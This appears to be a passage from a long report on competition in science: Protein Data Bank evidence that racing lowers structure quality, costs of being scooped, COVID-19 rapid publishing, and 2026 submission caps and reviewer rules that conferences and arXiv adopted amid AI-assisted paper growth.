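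Han and colleagues' result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' largely because of who suffers when something goes wrong. A team has more reason to be careful when it would lose its own progress than when everyone would share the harm. Han and colleagues report that their findings also hold for collective setbacks, but society can still recover from those and regulate. Armstrong and colleagues were concerned with a failure that nobody recovers from.

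All these models also simplify what a company does with its time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, several companies release models within weeks of one another, so a company that is well behind can still cause harm by releasing a poorly tested one. Some precautions also make a product better, since customers avoid a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. Competition may encourage companies to fix faults that customers notice quickly but give them much less reason to look for rare or delayed harms to other people.

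## Measured effects of races in structural biology and the pandemic, 2020 to 2025

The models of racing depend on quantities that are hard to observe, such as how much credit the loser keeps. Most fields have no record of when a project began, and a team that loses a race may drop its paper, leaving no record that it competed. Structural biology is an exception, and Hill and Stein used its records to test their model. The COVID-19 pandemic is a second, rougher test, because scientists and journals rushed a whole body of research at once.

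### Why the Protein Data Bank suits the question

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In the period Hill and Stein studied, the field mostly used X-ray crystallography. Researchers grew a protein into crystals, fired X-rays at the crystals in a large machine called a synchrotron, and fitted a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. A project could take many months or several years.

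The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held more than 150,000 structures by the time of the research. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure there before publication. Every entry lists the dates of deposit and public release, and most also list when the team collected its X-ray data. The structure stays hidden until the paper appears, or for a year if no paper does. The archive therefore includes finished projects that never became papers. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that he and Stein could still see the quality of those projects' experimental results.

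The archive also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino acid sequences, which shows when two teams have solved the structure of the same protein. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) traced a race over an enzyme that helps clear toxins. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and released it on 19 June, two months ahead. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team learned of the rival paper while its own was under review, and reported that the two structures were essentially identical.

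Each entry also has three objective quality scores. *Resolution* is the finest detail the X-ray data can distinguish, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so a lower number means a sharper picture. Below 1.5 ångströms scientists can make out individual atoms, and above 4 the positions of individual atoms are meaningless. *R-free* tests how well the model predicts about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside before fitting the model to the rest. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63. The third score counts parts of the protein's backbone that bend at implausible angles, which usually indicate mistakes. Hill and Stein combined the three scores into one index.

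### Do scientists rush the most important proteins?

Hill and Stein's model predicts that scientists rush the most promising projects. To test this, they estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They started with more than 4,000 characteristics that a scientist could have known in advance, such as the type of protein, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to select the characteristics that best predicted how highly cited the structure's paper would be in its first three years. Their measure of potential is the predicted citation rank. It accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in actual ranks, so it is a rough guide to what scientists thought at the time.

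Hill and Stein applied this measure to 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Their main results come from the 16,215 that university and company laboratories deposited. They counted a structure as contested if a second team had deposited the same protein before the first team's version became public. They measured speed by the time from data collection to deposit. This excludes the time spent growing crystals, often the slowest step, so they treat their results on speed more cautiously than those on quality.

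Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. About 10 per cent of the high-potential structures were in a race, compared with about 6 per cent of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, which is 11 per cent of the typical 1.8 years. These structures also scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

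When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the high-potential ones still had clearly lower quality, by about half a standard deviation. This suggests that the quality gap doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose fashionable proteins. The difference in speed shrank to about a month and a half and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the same scientist does worse work on high-potential proteins is therefore stronger than the evidence that she works faster on them.

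### Are important proteins simply harder?

A more serious alternative explanation is that important proteins are difficult to work with and would have yielded low-quality structures however long anyone spent on them. Hill and Stein first adjusted for the size of the molecule, which predicted quality well, but this reduced the estimated effect of potential by only about 10 per cent. Size is an incomplete measure of difficulty, though, because a single amino acid can determine whether a protein forms good crystals.

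Their better test compares other laboratories with structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that set out in the early 2000s to solve as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups care less about publishing first, and they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories. If important proteins are harder to solve, quality should fall as potential rises in both kinds of group. A steeper fall in the other laboratories is then more likely to come from competition.

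Structural genomics consortia and ordinary laboratories produced work of similar quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, the consortia took slightly longer and the ordinary laboratories hurried. With the consortia as a baseline, competition appeared to make the ordinary laboratories finish high-potential structures more than four months faster and to lower the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. The quality of the consortia's structures also fell as potential rose, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. High-potential proteins may be harder to work on, or the consortia may feel some competition too, in which case 0.4 is an underestimate.

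The comparison assumes that difficult proteins affect both groups equally. But a consortium with hundreds of targets can drop a difficult protein and try another, while a laboratory with a grant for one protein has to keep working on it. If the consortia skipped the hardest important proteins, some of the gap would come from their choice of proteins. The consortia also took an average of only 0.6 years from collecting data to depositing a structure, against 1.7 for other laboratories, largely because they seldom wrote a paper, so a short interval is not by itself a sign of haste.

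Comparing contested structures with uncontested ones is the simplest test of whether races lower quality, and it gives the weakest support. Scientists finished contested structures about five months sooner, but the quality of the two groups was almost the same. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that whether a race actually happened is a noisy measure of that fear. This is reasonable, but such noise should weaken the links with speed and quality in the same proportion, so it cannot fully explain why only the link with quality disappeared. Strong laboratories may enter more races and do better work in them, which would hide some of the damage to quality.

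To get around the noise, Hill and Stein used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, probably because they matter for medicine. This extra competition was associated with about two months less work and quality that was 0.2 standard deviations lower. Reading that as an effect of competition assumes that human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality. Hill and Stein checked that human proteins are no larger than others, but these proteins could still be harder to produce or crystallise.

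Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly assigned how likely they were to have a rival. Those told that a rival was almost certainly at work said they would submit after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly less checking. Their overall score for checking was 3.4 per cent lower, and their scores for repeating the key experiment and running additional ones were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The answers are hypothetical, and only about a tenth of the people invited replied, but because the assignment was random, differences in how difficult the proteins were cannot explain the results.

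Together, the tests make it likely that competition lowers the quality of important structures. The size of the effect is less certain, and scientists in the experiment gave up surprisingly few checks for the six months they said they would save.

### The cost of repairing rushed structures

A blurred structure can still show roughly how a protein works, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. One published rule of thumb is a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or better. About 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed the first threshold and 45 per cent missed the second. More drugs target proteins whose best available structure meets these thresholds than proteins whose best structure does not. This is weak evidence that good structures lead to drugs, because companies may also pay for better structures of proteins they already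 want to target.

Later teams restored about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. Hill and Stein measured this by replacing each first structure with the best one anyone eventually deposited. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1 years.

Hill and Stein valued each repeat deposit at the cost of a typical structure, about $120,000, because a new team usually has to start again. They counted 18,963 repeats under their strictest definition, which includes only those that fully restored the quality, and 54,816 when they included every repeat. The total cost since 1971 is therefore between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the cost per structure ranges from $80,000 to $160,000. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

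Hill and Stein call this range conservative because it leaves out the cost of waiting for better structures. It could also be too high. The calculation attributes every repeat to racing, but scientists would have solved some proteins again anyway as X-ray equipment improved. A repeat can also be cheaper than the original because scientists can start from the first structure. The figures are best read as Hill and Stein present them, as evidence that the cost could plausibly reach billions.

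### What losing a race costs

Hill and Stein (2025) measured the losses of scooped teams in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the published version of the study that described the Leiden race. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. In each race, the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public, so it had finished the work without seeing the winner's structure.

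The scooped teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than the winners, 88 per cent of whom published. They were 6 points less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals, where 32 per cent of the winners published. Over five years they received 21 per cent fewer citations. If the two papers in a race had 100 citations between them, the loser would have about 44, so these races are far from winner-takes-all.

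Differences in scientific ability do not seem to explain why winners were cited more. Winners were somewhat more likely to work at one of the top 50 universities, but their structures were almost identical in quality to the losers'. Adjusting for the teams' backgrounds also barely changed the results, so luck seems to decide most races this close.

Scooped papers lose citations mainly because of the journals they appear in. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the gap in citations shrank to about 4 per cent. Of the scooped papers that appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90 per cent were already under review when the rival's structure came out. This suggests that leading journals could remove much of the penalty by adopting scoop protection.

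Citations also depended on timing and reputation. Papers whose structures came out within a month of each other received equal citations, while a loser eight months behind received about half as many as the winner. Some of those slow teams may have had weaker projects, so the delay may not have caused the whole loss. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one received 65 per cent of their combined citations, but a lesser-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent.

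Losing a race also affected later careers, especially those of newer scientists. Among people who had been publishing for seven years or less, those who were scooped were 12 per cent less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences over the next five years. Their later work received 34 per cent fewer citations, while that of more experienced scientists who were scooped received 16 per cent fewer. Hill and Stein found no clear effect on the number of papers people published, and their ten-year estimates were smaller and imprecise.

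These figures probably understate the harm of being scooped earlier in a project, when a team can still give up without leaving a record. Some teams were scooped after collecting data but before depositing a structure. Those that carried on spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams scooped later. They solved more proteins for the same paper and wrote more about what the proteins do, but still received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winners.

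### What scientists fear

In a September 2019 survey, Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and that a rival had then published first in *Science*. The table compares their answers with the outcomes of real races. The middle column covers the races most like the imagined one, those in which the loser was scooped early and one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

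| | All projects or races | Most similar races | What biologists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped paper is published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost by the scooped paper | 21% | 14% | 59% |

The biologists were too pessimistic on every measure, although differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Hill and Stein counted only rival structures of nearly the same protein, whereas a biologist may feel scooped by any paper that makes the same point. Citation counts also don't capture some of what people fear losing, such as a job offer or a prize.

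Researchers decide when to publish according to what they expect, so an exaggerated fear of losing a race shortens their work as much as a justified one. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate racing, a researcher with no rival would work for 17.9 months. If she knew that losing would reduce her credit by 21 per cent, she would stop after about 16 months. If she expected a reduction of 59 per cent, she would stop after 10 or 11. Overestimating the penalty therefore shortens the project by about three times as much as the real penalty does.

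Secrecy probably helps sustain the fear of being scooped. Four fifths of the biologists said they rarely or never share findings before a journal publishes them. A scientist who rushes and is not scooped therefore cannot tell whether rushing helped or she had no rival. Publicising the real figures on scooping would be a low-cost remedy, but no one seems to have tested whether scientists who see them take longer over their work.

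### Fast publication during COVID-19

During the pandemic, scientists had a better reason to publish quickly than getting credit. In *Pandemic publishing* (2020), Serge Horbach examined 669 articles in 14 medical journals and found that the time from submission to publication fell by 49 per cent for papers on the coronavirus, mostly because peer review was faster. Papers on other subjects came out no faster, so the journals had given coronavirus papers priority.

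*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) compared 686 COVID-19 papers with earlier papers from the same journals. The median time to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 days for the earlier ones. The COVID-19 papers scored lower on the quality of their methods in every type of study. The comparison cannot show that faster review caused the lower scores, because doctors in crowded hospitals were collecting data under terrible conditions, and editors may have knowingly accepted weaker studies when nothing better existed.

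COVID-19 preprints changed more than others before journal publication. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, studied papers from the first four months of the pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract changed substantially for about 17 per cent of the COVID-19 papers and 7 per cent of the others. Most early conclusions therefore went through review without substantial change, at least among preprints that journals later published.

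The best-known retraction was of a study published in *The Lancet* on 22 May 2020, which linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates using records from a company called Surgisphere. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug within days. Outside researchers noticed implausible numbers, Surgisphere refused to let auditors see the data, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June. Readers corrected the record in two weeks, as defenders of fast publication would hope, but few papers have so many experts checking them.

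As early as 2020, some scientists called the retraction rate for COVID-19 papers alarming. Others replied that it was too early to compare it with the rate for other papers. Journals often take years to retract a paper, and close attention to a subject exposes more errors even if the work is no worse. Retraction counts are therefore a poor measure of the harm done by haste.

Early release also brought large benefits. Chinese and Australian scientists made the virus's genome public on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days later. In June, researchers on Britain's RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. British hospitals could begin using it that day, a month before the results appeared in a journal. Although the team released its results early, the trial was large, with about 6,400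 patients randomly assigned to receive the drug or usual care.

The first published structure of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein had a resolution of 3.5 ångströms. That is blurrier than the usual threshold for drug design, though the team used electron microscopy, for which resolution is calculated differently. The rough structure was still more useful in February 2020 than a sharp one would have been in the autumn, and Hill and Stein report that scientists cited the paper more than 10,000 times in five years.

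Haste did more harm when it affected the experiment itself. In AstraZeneca's vaccine trial, some volunteers received half a dose by mistake, which Hill and Stein say probably happened because of extreme time pressure. A team can add a missing analysis to a preprint later, but correcting this error would have meant recruiting new volunteers. Evidence from the pandemic therefore supports releasing finished results quickly much more than it supports hurrying the research.

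### Fields without an objective quality score

Few fields have quality scores like the Protein Data Bank's, so researchers elsewhere rely on substitutes such as citations, retractions and checklists of good methods. A checklist can miss a faulty measurement, and a paper can be highly cited because it is wrong. Haste may do just as much damage in these fields without any study detecting it.

Hill and Stein extended their experiment to fields including immunology, ecology, physics and social psychology, and received 8,237 replies from nearly 100,000 invitations. In every field, people who imagined a rival said they would finish sooner, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biologists were unusual mainly in how strongly they expected an important project to attract rivals. Competition therefore probably makes scientists rush in other fields too, but poor work may be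 less concentrated on the most important questions where scientists disagree about which questions those are.

Rushed work may be harder to correct outside structural biology. Biologists can see from an archive entry that a structure is blurred and decide whether to solve it again, but readers of an ordinary paper seldom know which checks the team skipped, so nobody may think to repeat the work until something built on it fails.

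## AI-assisted papers and limits on submissions, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers began using large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind it, to write and edit their papers. By 2026 LLMs could also run experiments, prove theorems and draft a complete paper from a short request. A specialist still needs several hours to assess a paper, and fluent prose is no longer a sign of careful work. Conferences and preprint servers received more papers than their reviewers and moderators could easily handle, and in 2026 many limited how much one person could submit.

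### The growth in submissions

ICLR received about 12,000 papers for its 2025 conference, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. These figures come from the Symposium on Theory of Computing, which cited them to explain its new rules. The 2027 figure exceeds the total for all earlier ICLR conferences combined, according to a tally Hiemstra (2026) passed on from another researcher.

The table shows how many reviews this would require at three per paper. The last column divides that total by 18,054, the number of people who reviewed for the 2026 conference.

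| Conference | Papers | Reviews needed | Reviews per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 2 |
| ICLR 2026 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 |
| ICLR 2027 | 60,000 | 180,000 | 10 |

ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews that year, or 4.2 per reviewer. With three reviews per paper in 2027, it would need about 180,000 reviews, and nearly 43,000 reviewers to keep to that average. If each review takes four hours, that is a year of full-time work for 400 people. The actual load would be heavier, because ICLR usually gets about four reviews per paper.

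Submissions have also grown at the journal TMLR, which has no deadlines, so conference deadlines don't explain all of this growth. The time TMLR took to receive 500 papers fell from about 60 days to 19. At three reviews a paper, the number of reviews its editors needed rose from 25 a day to 79.

ArXiv's growth also sped up, from about 10 per cent a year between 2016 and 2024 to about 40 per cent a year since. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that it received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Volunteer moderators screen every paper, and the September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for them and arXiv's staff.

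A few months earlier, the evidence for a surge in papers looked much weaker. The economist who writes as paulgp compared growth rates from 2022 to 2024 with those from 2024 to 2026. In arXiv's machine learning category, where he expected the biggest jump, papers grew by 18 per cent a year in both periods. Growth rose only from 14 to 19 per cent a year in economics and from 9 to 14 per cent in statistics. He also warned that dating papers by their latest revision creates a false surge.

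His data stop before the September record, and the machine learning category may not be where the surge was largest. Submissions to arXiv's separate artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026). Still, his data suggest that much of the acceleration came suddenly in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Better writing tools alone would probably have increased submissions sooner, so the likelier cause is the arrival of AI agents that can do most of the work on a paper.

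### More authors, or more papers from each?

The effect of a limit on papers per person depends on whether authors are writing more papers or there are more authors. If a conference receives 10,000 papers, a limit of five per person would halve the total if 1,000 people had sent ten each, but would not change it if 10,000 people had sent one each.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, answered this for computer science up to 2025. Like Fanelli and Larivière, they divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. The credits then add up to the number of papers, which gives an exact identity:

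P = A × Q

The number of papers in a year (P) is the number of people who published (A) multiplied by their average output (Q). Suppose a field grows from 100 papers by 50 authors to 200 papers by 90 authors. Average output rises from 2 to 2.22 papers. Li and colleagues divided such growth between the two factors by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm is 0.59 for the growth in authors, ln(90/50), and 0.69 for the growth in papers, ln(200/100). The extra authors therefore account for 85 per cent of the growth.

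The increase in the number of authors accounts for 98.9 per cent of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv from 2022 to 2025. The figure is 91.1 per cent when counting only first authors, who have usually done most of the work. The pattern was similar at ICLR, where submissions grew 23.9 times and the number of authors grew 25 times between the 2017 and 2025 conferences.

Individual researchers may still have changed what they did. The next table follows four groups of arXiv's computer science authors between 2021 and 2025.

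| Group | Authors | Average output in 2021 | Average output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Published before 2021 and again in 2025 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |

People who published in both years raised their output by 41 per cent, but the average for all authors barely changed because newcomers made up two thirds of the 2025 authors and produced only a third as much each.

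Some of the 41 per cent would have happened without AI. Someone who was a doctoral student in 2021 may have been running a small group by 2025 and contributing to several projects. The increases were very uneven. Among people in the top 5 per cent for first-author papers in 2018 to 2020 who were still publishing, average output rose by about a third from 2021 to 2025, but the median stayed at two papers a year. A small group with very high output pulled the average up. Li and colleagues' figures imply that the 0.8 per cent of authors with more than four papers' worth of credit in 2025 produced about 11 per cent of the papers.

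Authors who are new to arXiv are often experienced researchers. About three quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3 times while formal publications in the field only doubled, so part of the preprint growth comes from people posting work they would once have published only in a journal or conference.

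The decomposition also can't show how much of the growth AI caused. When an LLM helps an engineer write a first paper, the new author contributes to A. If AI mainly helps people who would otherwise have published nothing, it could greatly increase a conference's submissions without raising the average number of papers per author.

Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence that AI raises individual output in a study of about two million preprints, published in *Science* in 2025. They used changes in vocabulary to estimate when each author first used an LLM, then compared the author's later output with that of similar researchers who showed no sign of using one. Output rose by about a third among adopters on arXiv, and by more than half on two servers for biology and social science. They also found that elaborate writing had been a modest sign of a good paper, but was a sign of a weak one among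 papers written with LLMs.

The size of the gain is disputed. Li and colleagues cite a comment by the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues, who argue that dating adoption by the first detected paper exaggerates the gain. If a detector flags one AI-assisted paper in five, someone who writes four such papers in a year has a 59 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 20 per cent for someone who writes one. The apparent date of adoption therefore tends to fall in a productive year, and the method counts some of that productivity as an effect of the LLM.

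Li and colleagues' data end in 2025, before the largest jump, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Boboris writes that preprint servers are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author. But ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for language-processing conferences, received roughly 17,000 papers in May 2026, and 38 per cent came from authors for whom it could find no publication record. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) adds that most of these people submitted only one paper. The bigger problem may be prolific authors at arXiv and newcomers at conferences.

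### Limits on papers per person

The new rules differ in how many papers they allow and in their other requirements. In the table, CVPR stands for the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the largest in AI.

| Venue | Most papers per person | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, from October 2026 | 2 a month, with 3 in progress at once | Only the person who submits uses up the allowance |
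| ICLR 2027 | 20 | Only 1 if none of its authors qualifies as a reviewer |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 | Only 1 if none of its authors qualifies as a reviewer |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | 20 per cycle, 5 as first author | Each paper brings a reviewer or enters a lottery |
| STOC 2027 | 5 | Public submission under the authors' names, with a video |

TMLR has also introduced quotas. ArXiv's rule attracted the most attention because it applies to researchers in every subject the server covers. Before October 2026, its moderators decided for themselves when to restrain a prolific submitter. The new limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the ceiling of three papers in progress had existed since 2024.

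Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). Gault also lists measures arXiv had already tried. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not been peer reviewed, and in January 2026 it made it harder for new authors to join without an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit papers with invented references or other obviously unchecked AI text, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026).

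The cell biologist Prachee Avasthi made the fullest case against the cap. She argues that a rule for everybody is a poor way to handle a problem caused by a few people, and that it won't stop those few. ArXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so a business that sells fake papers can rotate its submitters. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same legitimately. Avasthi writes that the limit will instead affect a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years' work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Some prolific authors have also told journalists that there is an explanation for their output.

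Avasthi is right about the loophole, since five colleagues who take turns submitting can post ten papers a month. But they need five real accounts, and arXiv can see who is listed on each paper, so the rule still makes flooding the server harder. A fixed limit also saves moderators from deciding, and then defending, which productive people are suspicious.

Avasthi's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that preprint servers exist for incomplete work, such as a negative result or a single figure with its data. Another laboratory may be able to use such work months before the full paper is ready. ArXiv hopes the cap will lead authors to send only their strongest, most complete work. A limit on the number of papers gives people a reason to hold partial results back until they can combine them. That may produce better-checked papers, but it worsens a long-standing problem with the priority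 rule, which already discourages scientists from sharing such results.

ICLR set its limit so high that it affects hardly anyone. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* reports that fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and that nobody had more than 20 accepted. The organisers found it hard to imagine anybody contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but were reluctant to set a lower limit at short notice because junior researchers often can't control which papers their supervisor joins.

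ICLR's stricter rule targets papers by people who have never published at a major AI venue. About 20 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the list of reviewers, and about 40 per cent of those papers had authors who had submitted more than one of them. These made up about 8 per cent of all submissions, so the rule would have reduced reviewers' workload only slightly even if it had removed them all. ICLR expected the share to be much higher in 2027.

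### Public submissions and rushed drafts

STOC is much smaller than ICLR, with about 800 submissions in each of the last two years, but it expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 after two other theory conferences grew by 50 and 66 per cent. STOC's organisers worry about authors who use AI to solve an open problem without understanding the solution and then cannot answer questions about it on stage. Each submission must therefore include a video of an author explaining the result.

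STOC will also post every submission publicly under its authors' names, partly so that reviewers can use LLMs without breaching confidentiality and partly to encourage authors to submit finished papers rather than "unfinished drafts rushed to meet the deadline". Public posting is therefore meant to discourage haste, whereas most limits on the number of submissions target volume. Usually, only a few anonymous reviewers see a weak draft. If colleagues can read it, submitting it too early may damage the authors' reputation whether or not STOC accepts it.

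ICLR has long published rejected papers with their authors' names and keeps withdrawn papers online, yet its submissions tripled in a year, which gives some reason to doubt that publicity deters authors. Publicity may work better at STOC, where many researchers know one another and the names are visible from the start. It will probably do least to deter authors who have no reputation in the field to lose.

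Like a preprint, a public submission establishes a date for the work, so an author who fears a rival may want to submit sooner. That would work against the purpose of the rule. Conferences could offset this by protecting authors who are scooped. CVPR, for example, tells reviewers not to reject a paper solely because similar work appeared on or after 15 September 2026, eight weeks before its abstract deadline.

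### Requiring each paper to bring a reviewer

Other rules try to increase the number of reviewers. If most of the growth in papers comes from new authors, as Li and colleagues found up to 2025, those authors could provide the reviews needed for the extra papers, but only if they are qualified and do the work.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR asked at least one author of each paper to register to review three others, unless none of the authors qualified. If each paper gets three reviews, a team that does this supplies as many reviews as its paper needs. But one author can meet the requirement for several papers. The minimum for an author on three or more is six reviews, however many papers they submit, so someone with 20 papers, which need 60 reviews, could fulfil the requirement by writing six.

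ACL Rolling Review limits the number of papers it reviews to what its reviewers can handle. Under its policy, one reviewer can cover at most two papers and may have to write up to ten reviews. Papers without a reviewer enter a lottery for any remaining capacity, and the service rejects those that aren't selected without reading them.

ACL Rolling Review justified the policy by pointing to the extra work for teams that do provide reviewers. If 38 per cent of 17,000 papers come without a reviewer, the teams behind the other 10,500 have to write all 51,000 reviews, or 4.8 for each of their papers instead of three. When people asked it to let each newcomer submit one paper without providing a reviewer, it replied that most of the papers without reviewers already came from people who had submitted only one.

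Newcomers can reasonably complain that a good first paper may now be eliminated in a random draw before anyone reads it. ICLR's organisers admit that their rule will hurt some established researchers who come from another discipline. It may also hurt junior researchers with several sound papers that earlier reviewers treated badly. Papers without a qualified reviewer were accepted at about half the usual rate, but many were excellent. Li and colleagues recommend recognising experience from outside a venue's list. ACL Rolling Review has started to broaden its criteria and plans to match newcomers with mentors.

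A newcomer can avoid the limit by finding a qualified co-author, which could be good for both of them. Among people publishing in computer science for the first time, 71 per cent of those with an established co-author published again within three years, compared with 52 per cent of those on teams made up only of newcomers. Stronger students may find established co-authors more easily, so the partnership may not have caused the difference.

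The same rule tempts senior researchers to put their names on papers they did not work on. ICLR's organisers acknowledge this and are watching for it. Such favours require little reviewing under their rule, since six reviews can cover 20 papers. ACL Rolling Review limits this more tightly, because each reviewer can support only two papers and must vouch that both are ready for a leading conference. The reviewer need not be an author, so a colleague can support a paper without being falsely listed as one. The service can also penalise people who repeatedly endorse poor work.

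### Rewards for reviewers

Conferences can also reward good reviewers or punish bad ones. For 2026, ICML promised free registration to the best quarter of its reviewers. It also asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, so that organisers could recheck papers whose review scores disagreed strongly with the ranking. Ranking takes an author very little effort and uses knowledge that no reviewer has, such as which experiment the team never managed to repeat.

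ACL Rolling Review had announced a penalty earlier, in *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*. A team would have to sit out a cycle if one of its members reviewed very irresponsibly, for instance by failing to deliver a review and giving no warning. This gives co-authors a reason to remind one another about reviews, so the organisers don't have to.

Kim, Lee and Lee proposed in 2025 that authors should rate the reviews they receive and that conferences should reward good reviewers. Under a stricter version, a researcher would earn one credit for each review and spend three to submit a paper. Reviewing would then keep pace with submissions, and someone with few papers could save credits for a later year.

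The main danger of giving credits for each review is that it rewards fast reviews, just as judging careers by output rewards fast papers. Credits would need to depend on some measure of quality, but authors' ratings tend to reflect whether a review was favourable. A researcher whose employer ignores reviewing would also have little use for credits except to submit more papers. A credit system could keep a conference running, but it wouldn't by itself make anybody submit fewer papers.

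### Using AI to check papers

Using AI is the obvious way to get more reviewing from the same number of people, but the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra called the idea "completely insane". He suggested that conferences invite their speakers instead, which he thinks would bring in more women and more researchers from low-income countries. Organisers who choose well could achieve that. But peer review was meant to improve on invitation, because people tend to invite researchers they already know.

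In a 2026 experiment, ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed limited use of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) found that the policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that allowing LLMs didn't distort decisions. However, 22.5 per cent of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy said they had used one in a forbidden way. The two groups therefore behaved more alike than the rules intended, which would shrink any difference between their decisions. Only 1,486 of some 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, and those who broke the rules may have been less willing to reply. Agreement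 between the groups also doesn't show that either made the right decisions.

Many reviewers were using AI to write entire reviews before conferences had decided what to allow. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two detection programs on more than 75,000 reviews and alerted the responsible organisers when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated. It also searched submissions for references to papers that don't exist. This search raised many false alarms, so at least three people checked each flagged paper before ICLR could reject it. CVPR's more controlled approach for 2027 uses approved LLM tools at several stages of reviewing but doesn't let them score or accept papers.

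AI may be more useful before submission, when authors can still fix what it finds. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private comments on a draft. ICML offered the tool to authors, and *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey. Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35.4 per cent said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31 per cent ran new experiments because of it.

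Satisfied users are more likely to answer such a survey, and nobody checked whether the new experiments made the papers more reliable. Even so, the survey is some of the most direct evidence that anything tried in 2026 led authors to check their work more. It also suggests that many were about to submit papers with serious gaps. ICLR offered the tool for only a week in September, so an author whose experiment had a basic flaw would have had little time to repeat it.

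### Do limits give anyone more time?

In October, the first month of arXiv's author cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only 1 per cent. October is also usually busier. In 2024 arXiv received about 24,000 papers in October, up from 20,569 in September. The cap may therefore have slowed growth a little, but a single month isn't enough to tell, and submission counts don't measure the quality of the papers.

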